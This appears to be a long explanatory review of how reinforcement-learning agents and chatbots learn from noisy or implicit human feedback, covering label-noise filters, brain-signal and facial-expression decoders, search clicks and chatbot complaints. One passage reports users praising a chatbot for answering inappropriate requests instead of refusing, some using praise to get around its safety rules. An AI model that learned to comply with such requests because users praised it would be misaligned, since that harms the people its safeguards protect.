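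CANDERE-COACH, which Li, Das and Taylor introduced in 2024, filters feedback given while the agent acts. It extends COACH, the method that treats feedback as an advantage, with a classifier that learns to predict the trainer's feedback. The program uses the classifier to detect and relabel feedback that is probably wrong. Li, Das and Taylor report that agents learned successfully on three standard tasks with up to 40 per cent of the feedback wrong.

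Filters of this kind can also discard correct labels. If most early labels mark detours down, the reward model learns to predict low ratings for them, and a later correct label in favour of a detour looks like an error. Labels from a minority of people who want something different from the rest would look like errors for the same reason.

### Learning from the whole set of preferred clips

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) pools the comparisons instead of learning from each one separately. Its method, SARA, puts every clip that won a comparison in one set and every clip that lost in another, with ties in both. During training, it repeatedly divides each set at random into two groups and summarises each group as a list of numbers. It adjusts the summaries so that the two groups of winners look alike and differ from the groups of losers. The reward for new behaviour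 is its similarity to the summary of all the winners.

A reversed label puts a bad clip in the winning pile, but the clip has little influence on the summary because it has little in common with the other clips there. The drawback is that SARA doesn't keep track of which clips were compared. A good clip goes in the losing pile if it lost to an excellent one, and a poor clip goes in the winning pile if it beat a terrible one.

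Rajaram and colleagues used existing sets of 100 to 500 human comparisons and reversed 0, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of them at random. On one set for a hopping robot, SARA's score fell from 84.7 with no reversals to 82.9 with 20 per cent reversed, while the score of Preference Transformer, a method based on Bradley-Terry, fell from 74.5 to 49.8. With 40 per cent reversed, SARA's score fell to 65.8, and on one kitchen task it scored lowest of the four methods.

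Across six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat each of the three other methods in 16 to 18 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers report that all three advantages were statistically significant. The significance test treats the 24 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The scores are also erratic. One rival method's score fell from 108 to 29 as the error rate rose to 20 per cent, then recovered to 55 at 40 per cent.

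Yang and colleagues limit the damage in a related way. Their method first learns a description of behaviour without using any labels, so wrong labels can't distort it at that stage. The method then uses the comparisons to set only a few hundred numbers, which leaves less room for memorising mistakes than training a large network would. A later stage adjusts the description to fit the comparisons, so wrong labels can still affect it then.

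### Errors that a filter can't see

Nearly all these tests reversed labels with the same probability whatever the clips showed. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) instead reversed labels according to the content of the clips. It used the same six tasks as Cheng and colleagues and reversed 10 to 40 per cent of a simulated teacher's answers, with five runs for each setting. The table shows some of the scores with 40 per cent reversed.

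| Which labels the program reversed | RIME, two-legged walking | RIME, running | PEBBLE, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 120 | 309 | 234 |
| Pairs of clips with similar movements | 360 | 270 | 231 |
| Pairs that look similar to a neural network that compresses clips | 94 | 212 | 239 |
| Pairs chosen by differences in the force at the joints | 271 | 114 | 135 |
| Pairs the reward model finds hardest to separate | 113 | 2 | 188 |
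| Similar movements and hard for the reward model | 170 | 0.04 | 280 |
| Differences in force and hard for the reward model | 90 | 79 | 56 |
| Similar to the network and hard for the reward model | 84 | 251 | 344 |

In walking, errors on similar movements did the least damage, probably because similar clips earn similar rewards and the agent loses little by confusing them. Errors were more harmful on clips that the compressing network encodes similarly, which can still earn quite different rewards.

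On the running task, RIME had the most trouble with pairs that its reward model found hard to separate. If the model gives each clip a probability near 0.5, a correct label and a reversed one both have a loss of about 0.69, so a filter based on loss can't tell them apart. The clips may still differ in true value, because the model may not have learned the difference yet, and then the errors fall on the comparisons it most needs to learn from. Li and colleagues also tried reversing labels where the model already favored the wrong answer, so that the mistakes looked trustworthy. This did more damage than random reversals in running, but less in two-legged walking.

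At a 10 per cent error rate, errors that depended on content damaged RIME more than random errors did in 20 of 24 comparisons on the walking and running tasks. At 20 per cent, they did more damage in only 11. For the errors that combined force with the model's uncertainty, the researchers tried several mixtures of the two and picked one for each task and error rate, so the damage from these errors partly reflects that search.

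Li and colleagues' results support the claim that RIME's filter usually helps but can fail completely on errors it wasn't designed for. They conclude more broadly that methods with no protection against errors can outperform one built to handle them in most settings. But RIME was the only protected method they tested, and they compared it with the best of three unprotected ones. It failed to come first in 94 per cent of cases in running, 63 per cent in two-legged walking and 56 per cent in four-legged walking. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75 per cent of the time, so RIME did better than that in both walking tasks. Compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher average in 54 of the 84 settings with content-dependent errors, and most of its losses came in running.

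A developer who knows what kind of errors the teacher makes can train a better agent. When the errors fell on similar clips, Li and colleagues improved the walking of agents trained with RIME by giving less weight to comparisons of similar clips. This beat plain RIME at every error rate they tried, provided they knew the true rate. When they didn't know it, keeping only the half of the comparisons least likely to be mislabelled still helped if 30 or 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. They acknowledge that knowing the kind of error in advance is a strict assumption, and a developer can't learn it from the labels alone.

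They also used image-interpreting AI models as teachers. On a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model got 46 per cent of its comparisons wrong, mostly when the two images were similar. An agent trained on its labels scored −201 (scores nearer zero are better), while one trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. The two larger models made far fewer mistakes, but their agents did somewhat worse than agents trained with as many random errors. Each of these results comes from a single run. On a harder football task, all three models made too many mistakes to teach the agent to score a goal.

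### Tests with real people

The experiments with B-Pref's teachers and the 2026 study of content-dependent errors involved no human judges. Rajaram and colleagues started from human comparisons but added most of the known errors themselves. On the unaltered human labels, SARA came first in three of six tasks and beat Preference Transformer by an average of 1 point, compared with 5.5 points across all the error rates. Its advantage therefore appeared mostly when errors were added. The original labels presumably contained mistakes too, but either there were few or SARA was no better at handling them.

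In the most direct test, Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot, telling them only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of the students' 100 labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. Trained on these labels with RIME, the robot learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed one trained with PEBBLE.

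This result comes from one task with very few labellers, and the students may sometimes have had good reasons to disagree with the experts' formula. It also suggests that their errors weren't random. If 40 per cent of the labels had been reversed at random, 100 of them would have been worth about four perfect ones, while PEBBLE's developers had needed 50 careful comparisons to teach the same trick. The students probably made most of their mistakes on clips that were hard to tell apart.

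## How does an agent learn from reactions nobody meant as feedback?

If the maze agent's trainer winces at a wrong turn, she has judged the move without pressing a button. To learn from the wince, a system has to work out what it meant and which move caused it. Most systems do this in five steps:

1. A sensor records the person, usually through a camera or electrodes on her scalp.
2. A *decoder*, a program trained on earlier recordings, estimates whether she has just noticed a mistake.
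3. The system matches the estimate to something the agent did.
4. It turns the estimate into a number, such as −1 for a probable mistake.
5. The agent learns from that number, usually together with a reward of its own.

Both the person and the decoder can be wrong. Suppose she reacts to 90 per cent of the agent's mistakes and 10 per cent of its correct moves, and the decoder judges whether she reacted with 80 per cent accuracy. It reports a mistake after 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent, of the real mistakes, and after 26 per cent of the correct moves. If the agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 moves, that gives about 15 true alarms and 21 false ones. If it makes only 5 mistakes in 100, there are about 4 true alarms and 25 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true falls as the agent improves.

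The third step is easier with brain signals than with faces. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), a review of the field, reports that the error-related potential (ErrP) has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds. If the agent moves at known times, the program can extract the stretch of recording after each move. But the brain also produces a positive peak at about 300 milliseconds in response to rare events, and this peak is larger for rarer events. A decoder might therefore partly detect surprise, which would make a good agent's occasional mistakes easier to detect than a beginner's constant ones.

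### Watching an agent play three games

Xu and colleagues recorded people watching an agent play three games on a grid. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right toward a target at most three blocks away. In Catch, an egg falls one block at a time and a cart moves underneath to catch it. In the maze, the agent blinked if it hit a wall, so that observers could see what it had tried to do. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and each person watched each game for less than 15 minutes. The paper reports five participants, although one of its tables gives decoder accuracy for twelve.

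The decoder compares the 0.8 seconds of brain activity after each move with the average responses to correct and wrong moves. A regression turns the result into a score, and any score above a threshold counts as an ErrP.

#### Training a decoder without knowing the answers

Calculating those averages requires knowing which moves were wrong, which is what the agent is supposed to learn in a new task. To get around this, Xu and colleagues trained the decoder on Catch, where the best move is obvious, and then used it unchanged on the maze.

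They measured the decoder's performance by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong move a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect decoder scores 1.

| Game used for training | Game used for testing | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Maze | 0.89 |
| Catch | Maze | 0.81 |
| Wobble | Maze | 0.69 |
| Maze | Catch | 0.79 |
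| Maze | Wobble | 0.68 |

The Catch result shows that much of the signal carries over from Catch to the maze. Xu and colleagues describe it as capturing more than 80 per cent of the variability in the maze responses, but the result is an AUC, which doesn't measure variability. Wobble transferred less well in both directions and was the hardest game to decode even with its own data, with an AUC of 0.77. All three games involve small moves on a grid, so the results don't show whether the decoder would work for, say, a robot arm.

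#### A model of the observer's judgement

The simplest way to use the decoder is to ask for a label at every step of training and lower the agent's reward whenever an ErrP appears. The agent learned faster with all five people, but this took about 2,070 labels per person, or 52 minutes of continuous watching at 1.5 seconds a move.

Xu and colleagues' own method instead collects all the labels before training, from 10 or 20 complete attempts at the maze. A search program generates these attempts by favouring moves that have often led to the target or that it has rarely tried, so they cover much of the maze and still have a chance of reaching the target.

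The method assumes that the observer has an action value Q(s, a) in mind for every move, and approves of a move as often as she would have chosen it herself:

π(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / (the sum of exp(Q/α) over all the moves available in s)

This is the same formula as the first choice in a Plackett-Luce ranking, and 1/α corresponds to the rationality coefficient. If α is 1 and the four moves in a cell have values of 2, 0, 0 and 0, she approves of the best move with probability 0.71 and of each of the others with probability 0.10. The model fits less well if two moves are equally good. An observer might approve of both every time, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the model can't give both more than 0.5.

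The program then searches for the values of Q that best explain the decoded labels. Suppose the decoder marked a right turn as correct three times and as a mistake once, and there are no labels for the other moves in that cell. The paper says that the program maximises the log-likelihood, which would put the probability of approval, π, at 0.75. But its printed formula adds the probabilities of the labels without taking logarithms. In this example the sum is 3π + (1 − π), which is largest when π is 1, so the one mistake label would not affect the final fit. Either way, the program still ranks the right turn highest.

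#### A reward that fades

The fitted values have to become a reward for each step. Apart from an adjustment described below, the program uses

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the highest Q in the next state)

Suppose the best move in every cell has a value of 2, all other moves have a value of 0, and γ is 0.9. The reward is then 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 for a good step and 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8 for a bad one. Stepping forward and back gives a negative total reward, so this method avoids the loops that can arise when an agent simply adds up praise.

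The adjustment adds a number for each state, which changes the size of the rewards without changing which move is best. The program chooses these numbers to keep the rewards small across the labelled attempts and some extra, unlabelled moves. Otherwise, the patchy labels could produce large, erratic rewards in parts of the maze the observer hardly saw.

The agent multiplies this reward by 3 × exp(−e/80), where e is the number of attempts so far, and adds the result to the maze's own reward for reaching the target. The weight starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 attempts and 0.02 after 400. Wrong labels can therefore mislead the agent early on but have almost no influence later. Reducing the weight this way works only because the maze has its own reward. If the goal came only from the observer, the agent would soon have nothing left to learn from.

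#### Results

Xu and colleagues counted training as finished when the agent had reached the target in 32 attempts in a row. With human labels, the agent finished training 2.25 times as fast as without them. The method used an average of 506 labels per person, 75.56 per cent fewer than if it had asked for one at every step, which reduced the watching time to about 13 minutes.

The agent also learned faster than it did with a label at every step, which Xu and colleagues had expected to be fastest. One likely reason is that labeling every step penalizes the agent directly for each false alarm, while the model weighs each label against the others. In tests on two people, agents learned more slowly without the fading weight or without the adjustment for each state.

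Labels from all five people helped the agent learn, and it learned fastest with labels from the person whose brain signals were easiest to decode. But the experiment used a single small maze with a fixed target, where 20 attempts can cover most of the places the agent might go. In a larger task, labels collected in advance could miss much of what the agent does later, as happened when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start.

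The decoder's errors were also unevenly spread. Its average accuracy was 73 per cent for wrong moves and 70 per cent for correct ones, but for a typical person, accuracy varied about twice as much among wrong moves as among correct ones. Of the ten wrong moves it recognised best, nine took the agent into a wrong cell rather than leaving it in place. This error looks systematic, because more watching wouldn't make a bump into the wall any more noticeable. Xu and colleagues suggest that people react more strongly to some mistakes than others. This can't be confirmed from the accuracy figures, because they compare the decoder's output with the correct answer. If an observer didn't notice a mistake, the decoder is marked wrong even if it read her brain signals correctly.

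### Reading the trainer's face

A camera is cheaper and more comfortable than an electrode cap, but facial expressions are ambiguous. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa and colleagues, 2018) presented an early system that used a fixed rule to interpret the trainer's reactions. According to Cui and colleagues, an existing program classified the trainer's emotion, and the rule converted each emotion into a rating of the kind TAMER learns from. The system didn't adjust the rule to suit the task. If a smile always counts as praise, the agent gets a good rating for driving into a wall when the crash makes the trainer smile.

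#### Mario at the museum

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) used data to learn how trainers' facial expressions related to their ratings. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario, and the researchers kept data from 498 of them. The trainers pressed keys to rate the agent's behavior as good or bad while a camera filmed their faces. They gave much less feedback later in training than at the start, and this decline was the researchers' reason for studying faces.

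About half the trainers were falsely told that their facial expressions would also train the agent, when only their key presses did. Separately, some trainers saw a leaderboard that compared their agent with those of the friends or relatives training beside them.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed, using the two seconds of video around each key press. There were about 207,000 presses, and the researchers always tested the network on people whose videos they hadn't used to train it.

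| What trainers saw or heard | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor leaderboard | 66% |
| Told to use their faces | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy. If the network's errors were random, the rule from the previous section implies that labels with 66 per cent accuracy are worth about a tenth as much as perfect ones, and labels with 78 per cent accuracy about a third. Trainers who were told that their faces mattered moved their mouths more, and those who competed moved almost their whole faces more.

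To train agents on faces, Li and colleagues replayed each recorded session and replaced every key press with the network's prediction. They didn't train any agents on faces in real time. In the first three groups, the resulting agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth group, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the correct key each time. Both scores are low for a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level.

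Part of the problem was that the replay reduced every rating to good or bad. Many people eventually stopped teaching Mario to run to the right and started teaching extras that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms. Agents trained on the original ratings, which also varied in strength, recovered from the resulting drop in score, but agents trained on good-or-bad labels didn't, even when every label was correct. Li and colleagues suggest that a network that also predicted the strength of a rating might do better.

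Li and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from faces alone. Their replay gives this only limited support, because it used facial expressions only from moments when the trainer had pressed a key. Without key presses, a system would also have to work out whether a smile was a reaction to Mario or to someone nearby. The trainers were watching an agent that learned from their key presses, so they never saw or corrected the mistakes of one learning from their faces.

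### EMPATHIC

Cui and colleagues designed EMPATHIC to work without feedback buttons or an instruction to teach. It has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent do a task with a known reward, and a program learns to predict the reward from their reactions. In the second, the program uses people's reactions to an agent to predict a reward it hasn't been given.

For the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi earn 6 points for picking up a passenger, lose 1 for hitting a roadblock and lose 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers had chosen the taxi's route in advance and made sure it drove imperfectly. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did.

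Before training the program, six of the researchers tested whether people could do its task. They watched the recorded faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three objects by their apparent value. The researchers scored the rankings by *Kendall's τ* (tau), the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Guessing gives 0 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. They averaged 0.21, so they ordered about 60 per cent of the pairs correctly. One researcher reached 0.57, the only score clearly better than chance, and another did worse than guessing.

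The program takes measurements of facial muscle and head movements from the period before and after each event. It outputs the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. It receives no information about the game itself, so the same program can be used for another task. On recordings it hadn't trained on, from the same 17 people, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024).

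#### Learning while someone watches

To train the taxi in real time, the system starts by treating every ranking of the three objects as equally likely and updates the probabilities after each reaction. Suppose the taxi drives onto an unknown object, and the program reads the observer's face as a 60 per cent chance of +6, 25 per cent of −1 and 15 per cent of −5. If a second pickup of the same kind of object gets the same reading, the probability that it is worth +6 becomes

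0.6² / (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.81

Two uncertain readings therefore produce a fairly confident conclusion, provided their errors are independent. If the observer has a naturally cheerful face, they aren't.

Ten new people each watched one session. In nine sessions, the taxi earned more than a taxi that drove at random, and in seven, the system ended up giving the highest probability to a reward that leads to the best driving. Cui and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. The task was also much easier than learning a reward from scratch, since three objects can be ranked in only six ways and the system already knew how to drive well for each ranking.

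#### From taxis to recycling

Cui and colleagues then tried the program on a robot arm that was supposed to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin. The arm earned 2 points for a can and lost 1 for anything else. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven short recordings from a set of eight.

The robot arm's actions took longer than the taxi's, so a reaction could last longer than the program's time window. The researchers therefore averaged the program's readings over each whole recording, then over everyone who watched it. The resulting order of the eight recordings correlated with the true order (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

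This is good evidence that some of what the program learned about faces wasn't specific to taxis. But the program had already trained on these people's faces, and the result depended on averaging across the group. Rankings based on one person's face varied a lot. The robot also didn't learn anything in this test, because the program only ranked existing recordings.

The participants had nothing to do except watch, but Cui and colleagues note that people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks. Their program also doesn't account for changing expectations. If the first passenger pickup delights an observer and the tenth bores her, pickups would appear to lose value, much as a trainer's praise fades once an agent has mastered a move.

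### Brain signals for robot arms

Two studies from Korea University used brain signals to train a simulated robot arm, with a reward based on the decoder's probability. In the first, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), the arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. At each step the decoder estimated p, the probability of an ErrP, and the reward was proportional to 1 − p. An uncertain reading of 0.6 therefore lowers the reward less than a confident one of 0.95, whereas both would get the same yes-or-no label.

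The recordings came from an older public collection in which 12 people watched a real robot make mistakes. Each person's decoder learned from the other 11 people's recordings, so nobody needed their own calibration session. The decoders were 70 to 90 per cent accurate for most people.

Kim and colleagues compared three rewards. The sparse reward counted only successes and collisions, and the hand-written one also measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The third combined the sparse reward with the decoded brain signals. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 0 per cent of its tests with the sparse reward, 39 per cent with brain signals and 54 per cent with the hand-written reward. Kim and colleagues describe the last two results as comparable, although they differ by 15 percentage points. Both results also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 40 points.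 Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, contains the same results, so it isn't separate evidence.

The second study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), used the same 12 people's recordings for a similar task but trained the agent for longer. The brain-signal reward was 0.5 − p, where p is the estimated probability of an error. The reward is therefore close to zero when the reading is uncertain (p near 0.5) and negative when an error is probable.

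| Weight of the brain signals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's errors. In the first study, however, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. They also suggest that the high weight made the arm more cautious, because it had the fewest collisions, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.54 for the sparse reward. But the standard deviations were 15.17 and 9.49, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study had no hand-written reward for comparison.

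A more basic problem with both studies is that the 12 people never saw the simulated arm. Their brain activity was recorded in an earlier experiment with a different robot. For the recordings to serve as feedback on the arm, the program would have to play back a reaction to a mistake when the arm made a mistake, and a reaction to a correct action when it didn't. The papers describe the recordings as aligned in time, but they don't explain how the program matched them to the arm's behaviour. If it played them in order, the reward was unrelated to what the arm was doing.

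In the first study, people with more accurate decoders generally had better agents, which suggests that the recordings carried some information about the arm. Repeating the training with the same recordings in a random order would help test this. If the arm learned just as well, the improvement must come from something other than people's judgements, such as the way an extra, fluctuating reward changes how the agent explores. Until someone runs this test, or has people watch the arm itself, the results show that a decoder's probabilities can be used in robot training, but not that people's reactions taught the robot anything.

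Other researchers have tried *functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS), which uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) reports that programs could distinguish several levels of an agent's performance from the signals of people who were only watching. An ErrP decoder usually gives only a yes-or-no output, so fNIRS could give a more detailed evaluation. But blood flow responds over several seconds, which would make it hard to tell which of an agent's quick moves was bad. The paper calls its results groundwork for training agents this way.

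### How implicit are these reactions?

Cui and colleagues consider the feedback in *DQN-TAMER* explicit because participants had to teach with their facial expressions. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), an earlier fNIRS paper, calls such procedures partly explicit. The other studies differ in how much their participants knew and in the source of the labels used to train the decoder.

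| Study | What the participants were doing | What the decoder learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Silently assessing an agent's moves | Moves in Catch, where the right answer is known |
| Li and colleagues | Training an agent with keys, and in about half the cases with their faces as well | The trainers' own key presses |
| Cui and colleagues | Watching an agent that was earning them money | The known rewards in the taxi game |
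| Kim and colleagues (both studies) | Watching a real robot in an earlier experiment | Known mistakes by that robot |

Cui and colleagues' participants are the closest to bystanders because nobody asked them to judge anything, though they knew a camera was recording their reactions. Poole and Lee call brain signals *intrinsic feedback* and reserve "implicit" for social cues such as facial expressions. The distinction is useful because a smile is much easier to fake than an ErrP. But it doesn't capture the person's purpose, and Xu and colleagues' observers were still there to assess the agent.

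The results with faces also depended on how explicit the feedback was. Li and colleagues' agents learned noticeably more from faces than from random feedback only in the group that had the leaderboard and was told to use facial expressions. The group with neither had the most natural expressions, which were the hardest to read.

Besides implicit feedback, every decoder in the table needed a set of answers to learn from, either from key presses or from a task where the researchers already knew what was right. Those answers set the standard by which the decoder interprets later reactions. If Li and colleagues' trainers tended to press "good" too often, a network that predicted their presses perfectly would reproduce the same bias. With known rewards, the problem is that the observer may not share the task's standard. If she dislikes detours, she may react to a necessary one as if it were a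 mistake. The move is labeled correct in the training data, so the decoder learns to treat her reaction as a sign of approval, or as noise.

Feedback can also become more explicit once a system is in use. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a robot adapts to her facial expressions may start making faces to steer it, which could harm other people if the robot is in a hospital, for example. They also warn against reading people's reactions without their consent. But asking for consent makes steering more likely, because it means telling people that their reactions count, and some of them will then react with the robot in mind.

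## What can a system learn from how people use it?

A search engine can see how people react to its results by recording what they click, without a camera or electrodes. But clicks are hard to interpret as feedback on the results.

### Clicks as comparisons

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more.

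The first result may simply have been better. To check, the researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results for some students and asked separate judges which was more relevant. When the top result was better, students clicked only that one 15 times and only the one below it once. When the lower result was better, they still clicked only the top one 10 times and only the lower one 7 times. Joachims and colleagues suspect that people trusted the search engine's ranking. Students also clicked less relevant results when the researchers reversed the order of the whole page, so a click also depends on the other results shown.

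A click is therefore a poor rating, but it can still provide a comparison. Suppose a page lists five results and a user clicks the first, third and fifth. People mostly read from the top down, so she probably saw the second result before she clicked the third, and chose to skip it. The rule Joachims and colleagues tested treats a clicked result as better than every skipped result above it. Here it gives three comparisons:

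- The third result is better than the second.
- The fifth is better than the second.
- The fifth is better than the fourth.

The click on the first result gives no comparison, because she may have clicked it only out of trust.

When a judge preferred one of the two results, the rule agreed with the judge 80.8 per cent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. Reversing the order of Google's results didn't significantly change the rule's accuracy.

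Another rule treats a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it. It looked even more accurate, at 84.1 per cent, but mostly because it repeats Google's ranking. Someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored 62.4 per cent.

The skipping rule has the opposite problem, since it can only favour a lower result over a higher one. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) pointed out that a program could satisfy nearly all such comparisons by reversing the whole ranking. They prevented this by making the program keep the original order unless it had enough evidence to change it.

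A system can also learn from what people do after a failed search. Some users of Cornell University's library site, for example, searched for "Lexis Nexus", then corrected it to "Lexis Nexis". If a user clicks nothing, changes her query and then clicks a result, she would presumably have preferred that result to the ones she saw first. Such comparisons agreed with judges 84.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as judges agreed with each other.

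Radlinski and Joachims trained a new ranking on about six months of the library's searches. They then mixed its results with the old ranking's in a single list, so that neither had the better positions. People clicked more of the new ranking's results in 32 per cent of about 1,200 searches, more of the old one's in 20 per cent, and equal numbers of each in the rest.

In a second paper that year, *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, they simulated the searchers so that they could control the errors. The ranking improved even when 48 per cent of the comparisons were wrong, and the searchers' extra trust in the top results did no lasting harm. But the simulated searchers read from the top down, as the rule assumes. At a much larger scale, Agichtein, Brill and Dumais (2006) used 12 million interactions with a commercial search engine to improve the accuracy of its ranking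 by up to 31 per cent.

### What chatbot users reveal

A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so users have no other answers to skip. They still react to the answer they get, but most reactions have more than one explanation.

| What the user does | Likely meaning | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | The request was unclear |
| Corrects the answer | The answer was wrong | The user is wrong, or wants something new |
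| Asks for more detail | The answer left something out | The answer made her curious |
| Says thanks | The answer was good | She is polite to everyone |
| Regenerates the answer | The answer was bad | She wants several to choose from |
| Copies the answer | It was useful | She is showing a friend a silly mistake |
| Leaves | She has what she needed | She gave up |

Researchers usually call all of these implicit feedback, although a user who tells the chatbot "that's wrong" is deliberately evaluating its answer. Such a message is implicit only in that the user wants a better answer now and isn't trying to train anything.

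Complaints are much more common than praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27 per cent were new attempts at a request with some feedback added, and only 1.25 per cent were praise.

Using a model to identify feedback in user messages introduces further errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled every user message after the first in each of 108 conversations, then gave the same task to a smaller language model. Only 61 per cent of the messages the model marked as feedback were feedback, and it found 36 per cent of all the feedback messages.

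Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, receives five paragraphs, and replies, "Just the steps, please." The simplest way for a developer to use this reply is to label the long answer as bad and train the chatbot to give fewer like it. The developer can also have a model rewrite the answer as a list of steps, then train the chatbot to imitate the rewrite. Or the developer can pair the rewrite with the original, mark the rewrite as preferred, and train on the pair with direct preference optimization.

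### Does training on complaints help?

Liu and colleagues tested the first two approaches on two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the new answers. It wrote some with the user's complaint in view and others from the original request alone, because any answer by a stronger model was likely to be an improvement. These are the results for WildChat conversations on two tests, both scored by GPT-4:

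| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

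Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaint gave much worse scores than ignoring it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

A complaint can also mislead in a simpler way, by reflecting only what one user wants. In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A chatbot that learned from this might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers had a language model decide which complaints would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it judged that only 48 per cent would.

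Liu and colleagues also found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they found that people tended to praise a chatbot for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it. Some users were trying to get around its safety rules and used praise as encouragement.

Jin and colleagues got better results by filtering the rewrites they trained on. They had Llama, a small open model, rewrite its answers in response to users' complaints, and trained it to prefer the rewrites. A reward model scored both versions, taking into account a summary of what the user seemed to like, and they discarded any rewrite that scored below the original. They found this filtering essential. But it also means that the reward model's scores determine which complaints affect the training, so any bias in the reward model carries over.

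Their best-known result comes from a second method, which doesn't use rewrites. Llama wrote 64 answers to each request, and the program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The model trained this way won 77.9 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers. What people had said over many conversations affected the scores only through the summaries. The rewriting method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but the users in that experiment were simulated and pointed out faulty steps that human annotators had already found.

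### Learning from hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the reply without sorting it, rewriting the answer or scoring anything with a reward model. Their method relies on the chatbot's ability to understand a complaint.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The chatbot writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she had asked for yes or no only. The program shows the model the request again, this time with the objection included, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its original answer. The advantage of a token is

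ln(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

Suppose the objection lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.4 to 0.02 and raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.8. The comma's advantage is ln(0.02/0.4), or −3.0, and the advantage of "YES" is +0.13, so training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". Unlike a thumbs-down, this signal shows which part of the answer was at fault. An unrelated reply should barely change the probabilities, so the model should learn little from it.

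Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. One with 8 billion parameters improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A model half that size gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding questions. Neither of the other two gained as much as 2 points on any test. The conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT, so users were reacting to another model's answers. The method might work better with reactions to the answers of the model being trained.

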